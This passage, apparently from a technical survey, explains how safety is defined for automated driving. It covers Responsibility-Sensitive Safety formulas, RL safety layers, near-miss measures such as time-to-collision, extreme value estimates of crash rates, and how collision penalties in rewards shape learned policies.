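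These choices also determine how much traffic a road can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour with gaps of 56.5 metres and 2,400 with gaps of 25 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. A higher $b_{\max}$ covers more of the braking that happens on real roads, but requires larger gaps. The values could differ between human drivers and automated cars, which usually respond faster, and between dry roads and ice. A manufacturer that chose its own values could make state A count as safe or dangerous without changing the car.

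The values also depend on one another. Hasuo's proof of the formula assumes that $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$, and without this assumption the formula can permit a collision. Suppose the rear car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², the front car travels at 15 m/s and brakes at only 4 m/s², and both start braking immediately. The rear car stops in 25 metres and the front car in about 28, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the gap shrinks by about 3 metres before the two speeds are equal, so the cars would collide if they started closer than that. The formula misses this collision because it accounts for the gap only at the start and at the end.

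### Who has to respond

Cars on a road with several lanes often drive side by side, so RSS defines a safe lateral distance as well as a safe following distance. The lateral distance must leave a small margin between two cars even if both accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until they stop drifting. With a response time of 1 second, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 centimetres, two cars that keep to their lanes need 0.35 metres between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.13 metres.

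A situation is dangerous only if the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too small. The required reaction, called the proper response, depends on which distance became too small last. If one car follows another in the same lane, their lateral distance is already too small, and the situation becomes dangerous when the rear car gets too close. The rear car may then accelerate at up to $a$ during the response time, but afterwards it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than $b_{\max}$. If the cars are side by side and one drifts across, the lateral distance is the last to become too small, and the drifting car must stop moving sideways.

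Responsibility therefore depends on how a situation arose, whereas membership of the safe set depends only on the present state. In state B, a rear car braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop, but the gap and the front car's stopping distance add up to only 31.25 metres. A rear car that had responded properly all along would never be this close unless the front car had broken a rule or an assumption, for example by cutting in. The front car's driver is responsible for the danger if the front car cut in, but the learned policy is responsible if the rear car failed to slow down, even though the positions and speeds are the same in both cases.

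When another driver fails to respond properly, the car must still avoid a crash if it can do so without violating its duties towards anyone else. To plan the manoeuvre, the car predicts that the other vehicle will keep driving as it is, rather than do the worst possible thing.

At junctions, one route usually has priority. Under RSS, a car on the other route is at a safe distance while it can still stop before entering the priority route, and it must brake when it is about to lose that ability. Priority does not entitle a driver to hit anybody, so a driver who has a green light and enough room to stop must stop for a car stuck in the junction or a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against a red light. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, and the car hits them, the car is not considered responsible.

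### Why cars that comply do not collide

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that cars do not collide if they all follow these rules. Two cars that start at a safe distance cannot collide without first getting too close both longitudinally and laterally, which is when the situation becomes dangerous. At that moment, they still have the distance that the formula requires, which is just enough for the proper response to prevent contact. They respond until the situation is safe again or they no longer approach each other. If it is safe again, the same argument applies to each later dangerous moment.

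In heavy traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and follows the strictest one. The proof extends to this case because the rules never require conflicting actions. If they also required a driver to speed up when somebody approached too fast from behind, a car could have to speed up for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front at the same time, and the proof would fail.

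Part of the result holds even if other drivers misbehave. A car that responds properly never hits the car in front, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. But preventing all collisions requires everyone to comply, which Hasuo considers unrealistic while people are driving.

### What the formal versions reveal

Hasuo restates RSS in the style that computer scientists use to verify programs. Each rule consists of a condition that the car can check now, such as the minimum gap, and a proper response. One must then prove that the response prevents a collision if it starts while the condition holds, and that a car carrying it out behaves responsibly, so that other drivers can rely on it. The first claim is a theorem for one car following another. Hasuo argues for the second only informally, because his version states the five common-sense rules in words. A rigorous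 proof would require first turning those rules into mathematical conditions that fit the driving situation.

In his version, engineers still have to design a separate condition and response for each new situation, such as following, cutting in or crossing, and prove them separately. Some assumptions also do not come from any of the five rules. For instance, the following distance does not allow for a collision that stops the front car far more abruptly than its brakes could, such as a comet strike (Hasuo's example) or a crash into a stationary lorry.

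*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translate the rules of RSS into a logic of obligation and permission, partly to expose ambiguities that are easy to miss in ordinary language. In this logic, RSS obliges a car not to drive aggressively and permits it to drive assertively. The boundary between the two is likely to be ambiguous, because a word such as "recklessly" has no exact meaning until someone chooses the distances and accelerations.

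### RSS in a learned driving policy

The most direct way to combine RSS with reinforcement learning is an action mask. Before the network chooses an action, a program works out which actions the proper response allows and removes the rest. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) adds such a mask to a policy trained against an adversary, a second learned agent that disturbs the policy's observations and the behaviour of its surroundings. The adversarial training is meant to make the policy robust to these disturbances, and the mask is meant to prevent collisions.

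Alternatively, a safety filter, or safety layer, can apply RSS after the network has chosen an action. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a system in which the ordinary controller drives until it violates the RSS condition. A simpler controller then carries out the proper response, and the ordinary controller resumes once the condition holds with some margin. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving Based on Data-Driven Risk Quantification* (2024) describes an earlier RSS checker that supplied a learning agent with fallback actions during both training and evaluation. The SARL safety layer also does this.

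Suppose such a layer takes control in state A, with the values from the first row of the table. The front car continues at 20 m/s (72 km/h). After the one-second response time, the layer brakes at 4 m/s² for about 1.2 seconds, until the controlled car has slowed from 72 to about 55 km/h and the gap has grown to 28 metres, which is safe at the lower speed. The car behind now has to slow down too, although the original gap was not closing.

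RSS suits masks and layers well because the limits from different neighbours do not conflict, so the car always has a permitted action. But the program has to store when each situation became dangerous and which distance became too small last. A mask that uses only the current positions and speeds cannot distinguish a car that has cut in from one that the policy has followed too closely.

Developers can also put RSS into the reward. *PALCAS* (2026) trains roadside units to send lane-change and speed commands to connected cars. It scores each car on its longitudinal and lateral RSS distances, and adds this score to rewards for traffic efficiency, comfort and timely lane changes for priority vehicles. This gives the learner feedback long before a crash, but the RSS proof no longer applies, because a policy can leave a short gap if doing so earns enough reward from the other terms.

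The standard RSS distances may be too cautious for finding test cases. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult traffic scenarios, looks for situations that a car could physically survive but that the tested policy cannot handle, so it replaces these distances with a version based on physical limits.

### Can a formula settle who is to blame?

The main objection to RSS is that it replaces the duty of care, a legal and social standard, with fixed formulas. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the norms behind this duty change over time and become clearer as courts rule on accidents. A regulator can set the response time to one second, but a court may still decide that a careful driver would have left more room outside a school. Hasuo argues that RSS could help manufacturers by making clear in advance when they are liable. This works only if courts accept the formulas as a description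 of reasonable care, which no proof about the formulas can guarantee.

Even if everyone agreed on how to assign blame, a blameless car could still be dangerous. The rule on following distance allows the front car to brake at up to $b_{\max}$ for any reason. A policy that brakes sharply whenever it sees a shadow could comply even if cars kept hitting it from behind. The duty to take evasive action helps only a little, because it begins after another driver has failed to respond properly. The motorway study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff similarly excluded scenarios in which recorded vehicles drove into the back of the car driven by the learned policy. That exclusion is reasonable for judging the policy's decisions, but passengers can also be injured in crashes that someone else caused.

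### Learning who takes responsibility from human driving

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, agree that responsibility depends on the situation and on social norms. They criticise RSS and several other methods for relying on worst-case or static assumptions, and try to learn from recorded driving how people divide responsibility. Their method starts with a barrier function $h$ and gives each of $N$ cars its own condition:

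$$e_i + \frac{1}{N}\bigl(\alpha(h) + e_0\bigr) \ge s_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the effect of car $i$'s braking or steering on the rate at which $h$ changes, $e_0$ is the rate of change if no car brakes, accelerates or steers, and $\alpha(h)$ is how fast $h$ may fall. The term $s_i$ is car $i$'s extra responsibility in the present situation, which is zero if the cars share responsibility evenly and positive if car $i$ has to do more. The $s_i$ must add up to at least zero. If every car meets its own condition, the conditions add up to the usual barrier condition, and the cars stay in the safe set.

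In state B, the braking-distance barrier has $h = 6.25$ metres and $e_0 = -10$ m/s. Suppose $h$ may fall by at most its own value per second. The rear car must brake at 5.5 m/s² if it has to assume that the front car is braking fully. If the two cars share responsibility evenly, the rear car needs to brake at only 0.75 m/s², but the front car must accelerate at 1.5 m/s². If the rear car takes full responsibility and the front car only has to avoid braking, the rear car must brake at 1.5 m/s². This last division is closest to what drivers expect of each other.

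Cosner and colleagues train a model of $s_i$ so that the recorded actions of human drivers satisfy these conditions. This answers the objection that one fixed division cannot fit every situation. They test the resulting controller on real driving data and also use it to analyse unsafe driving after the fact. However, they point out that one cannot tell from the data whether a driver slowed down out of responsibility or wanted to go slower. Different divisions of responsibility can explain the same recording, so the learning method needs further assumptions to choose between them.

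The learned division also reflects what drivers do, which may differ from what they ought to do. If most drivers in the recordings follow too closely, the model will learn that as normal. The safety proof holds only if every car does its share, so a human driver who does less than the model predicts can still cause a collision. A filter designed for the worst case would have allowed for such a driver.

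### Responsibility among cooperating cars

A group of cars that learn together can use responsibility in a narrower way, to decide which of them should change its behaviour. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, train automated cars to merge onto a motorway among simulated human drivers. They hold a car responsible for risk that it could have avoided:

$$\text{responsibility} = \max\{0,\; R(\text{action taken}) - \text{average } R \text{ under a safer policy}\}$$

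To estimate the risk $R$ of an action, a learned model generates eight possible versions of the next second. Each version receives a penalty for collisions and short times-to-collision, and $R$ is the average of the two highest penalties. The estimate covers the risk to the car and to the other cars it influences. If a policy update would exceed the safety limits, the training algorithm corrects it and requires larger reductions in risk from cars with more responsibility.

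The researchers tested the method in 300 simulated episodes at each of three traffic densities. In the densest traffic, four or five automated cars shared the road with as many human-driven ones. The table shows how often all the cars on the ramp merged without a collision, and how often any collision occurred. The "equal responsibility" version treated all automated cars as equally responsible. The last columns show the best result on each measure among seven other methods.

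| Traffic | CARGO: merged | Crashed | Equal responsibility: merged | Crashed | Best other method: merged | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 88.0% | 2.0% | 59.3% | 7.0% | 83.3% | 2.3% |
| Medium | 50.7% | 2.7% | 49.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 5.7% |
| Dense | 31.0% | 4.7% | 13.0% | 6.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% |

The comparison with equal responsibility is the most informative, because it changes only how the algorithm divides responsibility. In dense traffic, assigning responsibility to individual cars more than doubled the rate of successful merging and raised the average speed from 13.9 to 22.0 m/s. The fall in crashes from 6.7 to 4.7 per cent is less certain, because results varied by a similar amount between training runs. The clearest benefit in dense traffic was therefore that cars not causing the risk no longer had to drive so slowly. Still, 64 per cent of the dense-traffic episodes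 ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge.

This kind of responsibility is far from legal blame, because a car bears less of it for a risky action that it usually takes. A court would hardly treat such a habit as reducing a driver's blame. The "safer policy" in the formula is the car's current policy with more weight on low-risk actions, so the standard depends on the car's own habits. Suppose a car can choose between an action with risk 4 and one with risk 1. With the weighting that Teng and colleagues use, its responsibility for taking the riskier action is 2.9 if it normally takes each action half the time, but only 0.5 if it normally takes the riskier one 99 per cent of the time.

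## Safety as distance from a crash: near-miss measures and learned risk

Safe sets and RSS start from equations of motion, whereas traffic-safety researchers start from what happens on real roads. Their main difficulty is that crashes are rare. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, cite 40,901 deaths from crashes in the United States in 2023, or 1.26 for every 100 million miles of driving. Crash reports also often lack information about how the people involved behaved beforehand, as *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) notes.

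Researchers therefore study traffic conflicts, encounters in which two road users would soon collide if neither changed speed or direction. They picture all encounters as a pyramid, with undisturbed ones at the base, conflicts and near misses above them, and crashes at the tip. From the lower layers they calculate surrogate safety measures, numbers that stand in for crashes. They can collect far more data this way, and in much less time, than by waiting for crashes.

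Jiao (2026), in *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, argues that risk needs a continuous measure because no hard boundary separates safe encounters from conflicts. On this view, a collision is usually the end of an increasingly tense interaction that can last seconds or even minutes, and rarely the result of one sudden mistake.

The safe set has a sharp boundary, but its position depends on the assumed response time. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², the rear car has to respond within 1.25 seconds in state A and within 0.31 seconds in state B. An engineer can therefore tell that state B is more dangerous without knowing the response time, because it leaves less time to respond.

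### Four measures of closeness

Time-to-collision (TTC) is one of the most widely used measures. It divides the gap by the speed at which the gap is closing:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v - v_{\text{front}}} \quad \text{if } v > v_{\text{front}}, \text{ and infinite otherwise}$$

Time headway is the time the rear car needs to reach the point where the front car's front bumper is now. With $L$ for the length of the front car, it is

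$$\text{headway} = \frac{\text{gap} + L}{v}$$

The needed deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent contact if the front car held its speed and the rear car responded at once:

$$a_{\text{needed}} = \frac{(v - v_{\text{front}})^2}{2 \cdot \text{gap}} \quad \text{if } v > v_{\text{front}}, \text{ and zero otherwise}$$

Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to crossing paths. It is the time between the moment when one road user leaves the area where the paths cross and the moment when the other arrives there:

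$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second arrives}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

The table gives the values for the two example states, with a front car 5 metres long.

| Measure | State A | State B | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | infinite | 2.5 s | short gaps at equal speeds |
| Time headway | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | whether the gap is closing |
| Needed deceleration | 0 | 2 m/s² | delays, and braking by the front car |
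| PET | does not apply | does not apply | crashes that hard braking prevented |

TTC shows no danger in state A because it assumes that both cars will keep their present speeds and so never collide. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car keeps its speed, they collide 2.5 seconds later. One second after the braking starts, the gap is 21 metres and closing at 8 m/s. TTC has fallen from infinity to 2.6 seconds, but only 1.5 seconds remain, because the front car is still slowing down. Modified TTC, which assumes constant acceleration instead of constant speed, gives the correct 1.5 seconds, but it is also infinite before the front car brakes.

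The needed deceleration has the same weakness. If the front car brakes fully, the rear car must immediately brake at 4 m/s² in state A and 6.4 m/s² in state B, compared with the 0 and 2 m/s² in the table. Time headway reflects the short gap in state A, but it has the same value in state B, where the danger is much greater.

PET misses a different kind of danger, such as an emergency stop just short of a pedestrian. If the driver waits and then drives on, the pedestrian has left the crossing area long before the car arrives, so PET is several seconds and the encounter looks harmless. PET is also available only after the event (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*), so a safety filter cannot use it. The same review, which covers 56 sources, concludes that no single measure is valid for every type of conflict.

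### Collisions from the side

Ordinary TTC also misses sideswipes. Suppose two cars drive side by side at the same speed, 1.5 metres apart, and one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s. They will touch in 3 seconds, but TTC is infinite because neither car is catching up with the other.

Two-dimensional TTC makes one calculation along the road and another across it. The longitudinal calculation finds when the gap ahead would close, then checks whether the vehicles would overlap sideways at that moment. The lateral calculation finds when the gap between their sides would close, then checks whether they would still be alongside each other. If a check fails, that direction gets an infinite value. The final measure is the smaller of the two:

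$$\text{TTC}_{2D} = \min\{\text{TTC}_{\text{lon}},\; \text{TTC}_{\text{lat}}\}$$

In the example, the lateral calculation gives 3 seconds. If the drifting car were also 3 m/s faster, it would be 9 metres ahead by then. Since the cars are 5 metres long, it would have passed completely, and the measure would correctly give infinity.

An earlier version of this formula assumed that both vehicles point in the same direction. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, removed this assumption and extended the formula to lorries whose cab and trailer can point in different directions. They tested the new measures in CARLA, a driving simulator, in 30 scenarios where a lorry cuts in front of a car. The new measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, compared with 7 of 15 for the earlier formula. The scenarios were synthetic collisions,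 so the results are better evidence about missed collisions than about false alarms in ordinary traffic.

Anis and colleagues go further by modelling each vehicle as a rectangle and predicting its movement over the next 3 seconds, assuming constant acceleration and steering. They check for contact with kerbs and central reservations as well as with other vehicles. However, they detect contact between vehicles only by checking whether a corner of one rectangle comes close to a corner of the other. This could miss a collision in which one car's corner hits the middle of another car's side, because no two corners need be close.

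### What a fixed threshold means

To count near misses, researchers must choose a threshold. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a benchmark of 300,000 driving scenarios written by language models, classes a simulated drive as unsafe if its TTC ever falls below 0.5 seconds, and sets the threshold for a near miss at 1.0 second. The paper justifies these values only as "consistent with established traffic safety analysis standards".

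In the earlier example of two cars approaching a wall, a fixed TTC threshold flagged the car that could stop and missed the one that could not. Combining the formulas above shows why:

$$a_{\text{needed}} = \frac{v - v_{\text{front}}}{2 \cdot \text{TTC}}$$

At a TTC of 0.5 seconds, the needed deceleration in m/s² equals the closing speed in m/s. A car closing at 2 m/s needs only gentle braking of 2 m/s², but at 10 m/s it needs 10 m/s², more than good brakes can deliver, so it will crash unless it steers away or the other car speeds up.

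Another problem is that Ferrag and colleagues calculate TTC by dividing the distance between the two cars' positions by the closing speed, without subtracting the length of a car. If the positions are the centres of cars 5 metres long, two cars closing at 5 m/s touch when the calculated TTC is still 1.0 second. An encounter at that speed could then count as a near miss only if the cars crashed. The final labels also have no category for near misses, so a drive with a minimum TTC of 0.6 seconds can be labelled "safe_goal" if the car stopped at a red light and later crossed on green.

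nuPlan, the benchmark on which *DriveZero* outscored a replay of human driving, also uses minimum TTC. According to Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, nuPlan combines it with progress and comfort into one score, which falls to zero if the car causes a collision. A policy can therefore gain points by driving faster or more smoothly even if it leaves less time to react. Developers who put near-miss measures into a training reward face the same problem, because the chosen threshold becomes part of what the policy learns.

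### Risk learned from ordinary driving

Researchers can train a model to recognise unusual encounters instead of choosing a threshold. Jiao's Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) learns from ordinary driving, without labelled examples of crashes or near-crashes. It learns a distribution of the space road users leave around each other in each context, which includes factors such as relative speed, weather, lighting and road surface. It then uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare events, to estimate the risk posed by an unusually small spacing.

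As an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of drivers leave a gap of less than 25 metres in the context of state A, but only 1 per cent do in that of state B. The chance that a 25-metre gap would be the smallest of 101 gaps is the chance that the 100 other drivers all leave more. This is $0.7^{100}$, or practically zero, in state A and $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, in state B. The same gap is therefore ordinary in state A and extreme in state B, and this can be worked out without choosing a TTC threshold.

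Jiao tested GSSM on reconstructed events from the SHRP2 Naturalistic Driving Study, a large American project that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, including crashes and near-crashes. GSSM was not trained on these events. It performed better with more training data, and information about the weather, lighting and road surface helped it detect dangerous events. An earlier version of the method, which also adapts to context, gave warnings that were more accurate and came sooner than those from existing measures.

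These results support using GSSM for warnings, but a measure can rank encounters well without giving the right probability of a crash. The model also treats unusual behavior as dangerous and common behavior as safe. If most drivers follow too closely in rain, it can treat a short gap on a wet road as safe. It can also treat an automated car as dangerous when the car safely does something people rarely do, such as passing through a narrow space at walking pace.

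Luo and colleagues limit how far their model can depart from physics. Their measure, FutureRisk, compares the time until a critical event with the time a car needs to deal with it. The calculation for the needed time starts from a simple formula:

$$\tau = t_{\text{react}} + \frac{v_{\text{close}}}{a_{\text{avail}}} + \epsilon$$

Here $t_{\text{react}}$ is the reaction time, $v_{\text{close}}$ the closing speed, $a_{\text{avail}}$ the available braking and ε a small allowance for uncertainty. A neural network adjusts the result to the context, but can at most halve or double it. With a reaction time of 1 second, braking of 8 m/s² and no allowance, τ is 2.25 seconds in state B, and the network can change this to between about 1.1 and 4.5 seconds. If both cars keep their speeds, they touch after 2.5 seconds, so the same state can still be rated fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on the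 network's adjustment.

The risk is roughly the probability that the critical event happens before the car can deal with it. Another learned correction, also limited in size, refines this estimate.

Luo and colleagues train the model on examples of critical events, which they define as collisions and moments when either road user brakes or swerves harder than in 95 per cent of comparable moments in the same dataset. This threshold adapts to each type of encounter, but because it is relative, about 5 per cent of moments exceed it in every dataset, whether the recorded drivers were careful or reckless. If a driver never notices the danger and so does not brake or swerve, the encounter counts only if the other road user reacts hard enough or the two collide.

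On two simulated datasets, DeepAccident and Bench2Drive, FutureRisk agreed with recorded collisions more closely than existing measures did. It also worked on a dataset it had not been trained on, which is better evidence, because a model trained partly on collisions should be good at recognising similar ones. FutureRisk scores a drive afterwards, using what the other road users actually did, so it cannot act as a filter in the car. The score rises with the number of neighbours, and five neighbours with a risk of 10 per cent each give a total of 41 per cent. Luo and colleagues therefore compare drives only in matching traffic.

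Risk can also depend on who is driving, since a skilled driver may handle a situation that a novice cannot. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds this into its definition of risk. An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses how far ahead in time to plan each manoeuvre, and a shorter planning time means a higher risk, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The weakness of this measure is that an agent that fails to recognise a hazard will plan far ahead and so receive a low risk score when the score should be high.

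### How bad the crash would be

These measures describe how close or how likely a collision is, but none distinguishes a scraped bumper from a fatal crash. Jiao argues that estimating likelihood should take priority over estimating severity if the aim is to prevent collisions. But severity matters most when a car can no longer avoid a collision and must still choose how to brake and steer.

Crash researchers usually start with delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact. It depends on the closing speed at impact and on both masses. If the vehicles move together afterwards, the change for vehicle 1 is

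$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\, v_{\text{impact}}$$

An injury-risk function then turns delta-V into a probability. A common choice is the logistic curve:

$$P(\text{injury}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta v)}}$$

Researchers estimate $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ from crashes with known delta-V and injuries. They need separate curves for different injuries, directions of impact and types of road user. Pedestrians, for example, need their own curve because they have little mass and no protective shell.

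With the illustrative values $\beta_0 = -6$ and $\beta_1 = 0.4$ per m/s, the injury risk is 50 per cent at a delta-V of 15 m/s. If neither car in state B changes speed, they collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s. If their masses are equal, each has a delta-V of 5 m/s and the injury risk is 1.8 per cent. If a 1.5-tonne car instead hits a 30-tonne lorry at the same closing speed, the TTC is the same, but the car's delta-V is 9.5 m/s and the risk to its occupants is about 10 per cent.

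Severity still matters once a car is outside the safe set. A car that is 3 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s cannot avoid a crash by braking at 8 m/s², but braking reduces the impact speed to 7.2 m/s. With the same curve and equal masses, the injury risk falls from 1.8 to about 1.0 per cent. Membership of the safe set does not distinguish braking from not braking here, since the car is outside the set either way.

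To account for both the likelihood and severity of a crash, engineers can multiply its probability by the probability of injury if it happens. The result is only as accurate as the estimate of crash probability, which is difficult to make from near misses.

### From near misses to crash probabilities

Extreme value theory uses less rare events to estimate how often a very rare one happens. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Traffic researchers use it to estimate crash rates from near misses, treating a crash as a near miss in which time to collision (TTC) reached zero.

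They divide the recordings into blocks, such as periods of several minutes or single encounters, and keep only the shortest TTC from each. They then reverse the sign, so that $x = -\text{TTC}$ and larger values are more dangerous. A TTC of 0.5 seconds becomes −0.5, and contact stays at 0.

Next they fit a curve to these extremes. For the largest values from many long blocks, the theory recommends the generalised extreme value distribution, which gives the probability that a block's worst value is no more than $x$:

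$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here μ sets where the extremes are centred, and σ sets how widely they spread. The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly the tail decays. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a fixed point, and the model gives anything beyond it zero probability.

Finally, they extend the curve to contact. The estimated probability of a crash in one block is

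$$P(\text{crash}) = 1 - G(0)$$

Adding up these probabilities gives an expected number of crashes, even if the recordings contain none.

The estimate depends heavily on ξ. The table uses μ = −1.9 and σ = 0.55. These are close to the values Anis and colleagues estimated for encounters between vehicles at junctions, before the model adds the effects of speed, distance and other conditions.

| Shape parameter ξ | Estimated probability of a crash per encounter |
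|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% |
| −0.1 | 1.4% |
| −0.2 | 0.3% |
| −0.3 | 0 |

Anis and colleagues estimated ξ at about −0.68 for these encounters. With that value, the tail ends at a TTC of 1.1 seconds, so the model assigns zero probability to a crash under baseline conditions. Crashes become possible in the model only when other conditions, such as a higher closing speed, shift the whole distribution closer to contact. The researchers interpret the negative value as a physical and behavioural limit on how severe a near miss can become. That may describe near misses well, but a limit short of contact cannot hold in general, because crashes happen at junctions.

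Researchers can use every event beyond a threshold rather than blocks, for example every encounter with a TTC below 1 second. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) describes this peaks-over-threshold method and block maxima as the two main approaches. A strict threshold leaves few events to fit, while a loose one includes ordinary driving that may carry little information about crashes. Anis and colleagues chose blocks partly because they consider the other method highly sensitive to its threshold, though they acknowledge that there is no agreed block length. They treated each encounter as a block of up to 11 seconds, with ten measurements per second. The theory assumes many independent measurements in a block, but successive measurements of the same two cars are far from independent.

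### Do near misses predict crashes?

Extreme value theory can only extend a pattern, and the central dispute about near-miss measures is whether that pattern continues to the point of a crash. Jiao concludes that extreme conflicts are statistically related to everyday interactions, so a model can learn about crashes before any occur. This is reasonable if most crashes would have been near misses had somebody reacted slightly sooner. But some crashes happen because a driver is asleep or looking at a phone and doesn't react at all. Near misses among attentive drivers may be of little use for estimating how often that happens.

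Anis and colleagues provide some of the most detailed recent evidence, from 10 junctions and 18 stretches of road along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They used Argoverse-2, a dataset recorded by self-driving test cars. Their model estimated the risk of each encounter from the vehicles' movements and features of the road, such as lane width. They fitted it to 70 per cent of the encounters and tested whether it could identify the most severe encounters in the remaining 30 per cent.

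The researchers summarise the results as an area under the curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen severe encounter a higher risk than a randomly chosen milder one, so guessing would score 0.5. For encounters between vehicles, the model scored 0.89 on stretches of road and 0.82 at junctions. For encounters with kerbs and central reservations, the corresponding scores were 0.79 and 0.75.

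These scores are weak evidence about crashes. "Severe" meant that TTC had fallen below a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds, so the model was predicting near misses. The task was also easy, because the model's inputs included the distance and relative speed at the moment when TTC was shortest. TTC is roughly distance divided by relative speed, so the model could calculate much of the answer. A useful forecast would have to use information from before that moment.

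In the test, the model predicted too many encounters beyond the strictest thresholds and too few beyond the milder ones. The strictest thresholds are closest to contact, so the model has to be accurate there for its crash estimates to be right.

The recordings have limits too. Argoverse-2 deliberately includes more unusual and complicated interactions than ordinary traffic, so Anis and colleagues warn that their risk estimates apply only to such situations. The tracks also contain errors. Salah and colleagues note that a system can detect vehicles well and still produce tracks too unstable for measuring conflicts. If a car's measured position jumps sideways by 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second, the car seems to be moving sideways at 2 m/s. For two cars 1.5 metres apart, that error alone could produce a TTC of 0.75 seconds. Smoothing removes such jumps but can hide real manoeuvres. Anis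 and colleagues smoothed each vehicle's speed over a window of 11 seconds, the length of a whole recording, which could make sudden braking look gradual.

The crash records for Biscayne Boulevard were too imprecise to match with individual near misses, so the researchers could not compare their estimates with real crashes. They describe the result as a measure of extreme conflict risk, not a prediction of observed crashes.

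A comparison between places can use less precise records. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), for example, proposes hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on road segments. Such comparisons must account for traffic volume, because a busy road will have more hard braking and more crashes even if the two are unrelated. Even a strong correlation between the two across places would not show that a particular car's near misses predict its own crashes.

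To settle the dispute, researchers would need continuous recordings of ordinary traffic and the exact time and place of every crash. They would have to fix the measure, the threshold and the block length before looking at the crashes, then predict the number of crashes at places and times they had not used to fit the model. About 100 crashes would measure the overall rate to within roughly 20 per cent, but comparing places or types of crash would take more. Studying changes to roads or vehicles would also help. If near misses are a valid measure of crash risk and a new junction layout halves them, crashes there should fall by about as much as the model predicts.

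A relationship between near misses and crashes that holds for human drivers might not hold for a learned driving policy. One policy may follow closely and brake late but very reliably, which would produce many near misses and few crashes. Another may keep generous gaps around every vehicle it detects but drive into an object it fails to recognise, with hardly any near misses on record before the crash. Developers would therefore have to check the relationship on automated cars, and check it again when a new version of the policy drives differently.

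## Safety as a cost limited during training

Safe sets and RSS depend on assumptions about other drivers, and near-miss measures depend on thresholds or recordings. A simulator can detect a collision without any of these. Many reinforcement learning researchers therefore attach a cost to collisions and other unsafe events, and use training to identify which actions lead to them.

This approach needs no exact model of traffic beyond the simulator itself, so engineers can extend it to roundabouts or cyclists by adding them to the simulator instead of proving a new theorem. Methods that force each action into a safe set are better at keeping the car safe from moment to moment, but *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that they usually require an accurate model of the car's dynamics or other prior knowledge. Costs also let a policy weigh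 one risk against another. For example, it may accept the small risk of crossing a lane marking to leave a cyclist more room.

The disadvantage is that the resulting behaviour depends on numbers that somebody has to choose, and their consequences are easy to misjudge.

### What a collision penalty permits

The simplest cost is a fixed penalty inside the reward. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. If it crashes on a fraction $q$ of its trips, its average score is

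$$(1-q)\cdot 1 - q \cdot 10 = 1 - 11q$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is below 1/11, so training favours driving over staying parked even if the car crashes on one trip in twelve. At 1/11, the indifference point, driving and staying parked score the same. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, this corresponds to one crash every 105 km. Lowering the indifference point to one crash in 100,000 trips would require a penalty of 99,999 points.

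*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to nine published reward functions that were described in enough detail for the calculation. Seven of the nine gave driving a higher score than staying parked even if the car was certain to crash halfway through the trip. Under the strictest of the nine, a policy would have been acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The reward functions came from research papers, not commercial systems, and one was for a racing video game.

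A reward that includes points for progress can easily favour a crash. If a car earns 1 point for every 10 metres and loses 50 for a crash, a 2-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway scores +50. A penalty for lost time can have the same effect. In their review of reward functions, Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car facing a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but if the car loses 0.2 points every tenth of a second and the discount factor is 0.99, waiting forever scores −20, which is worse than the −10 for a crash.

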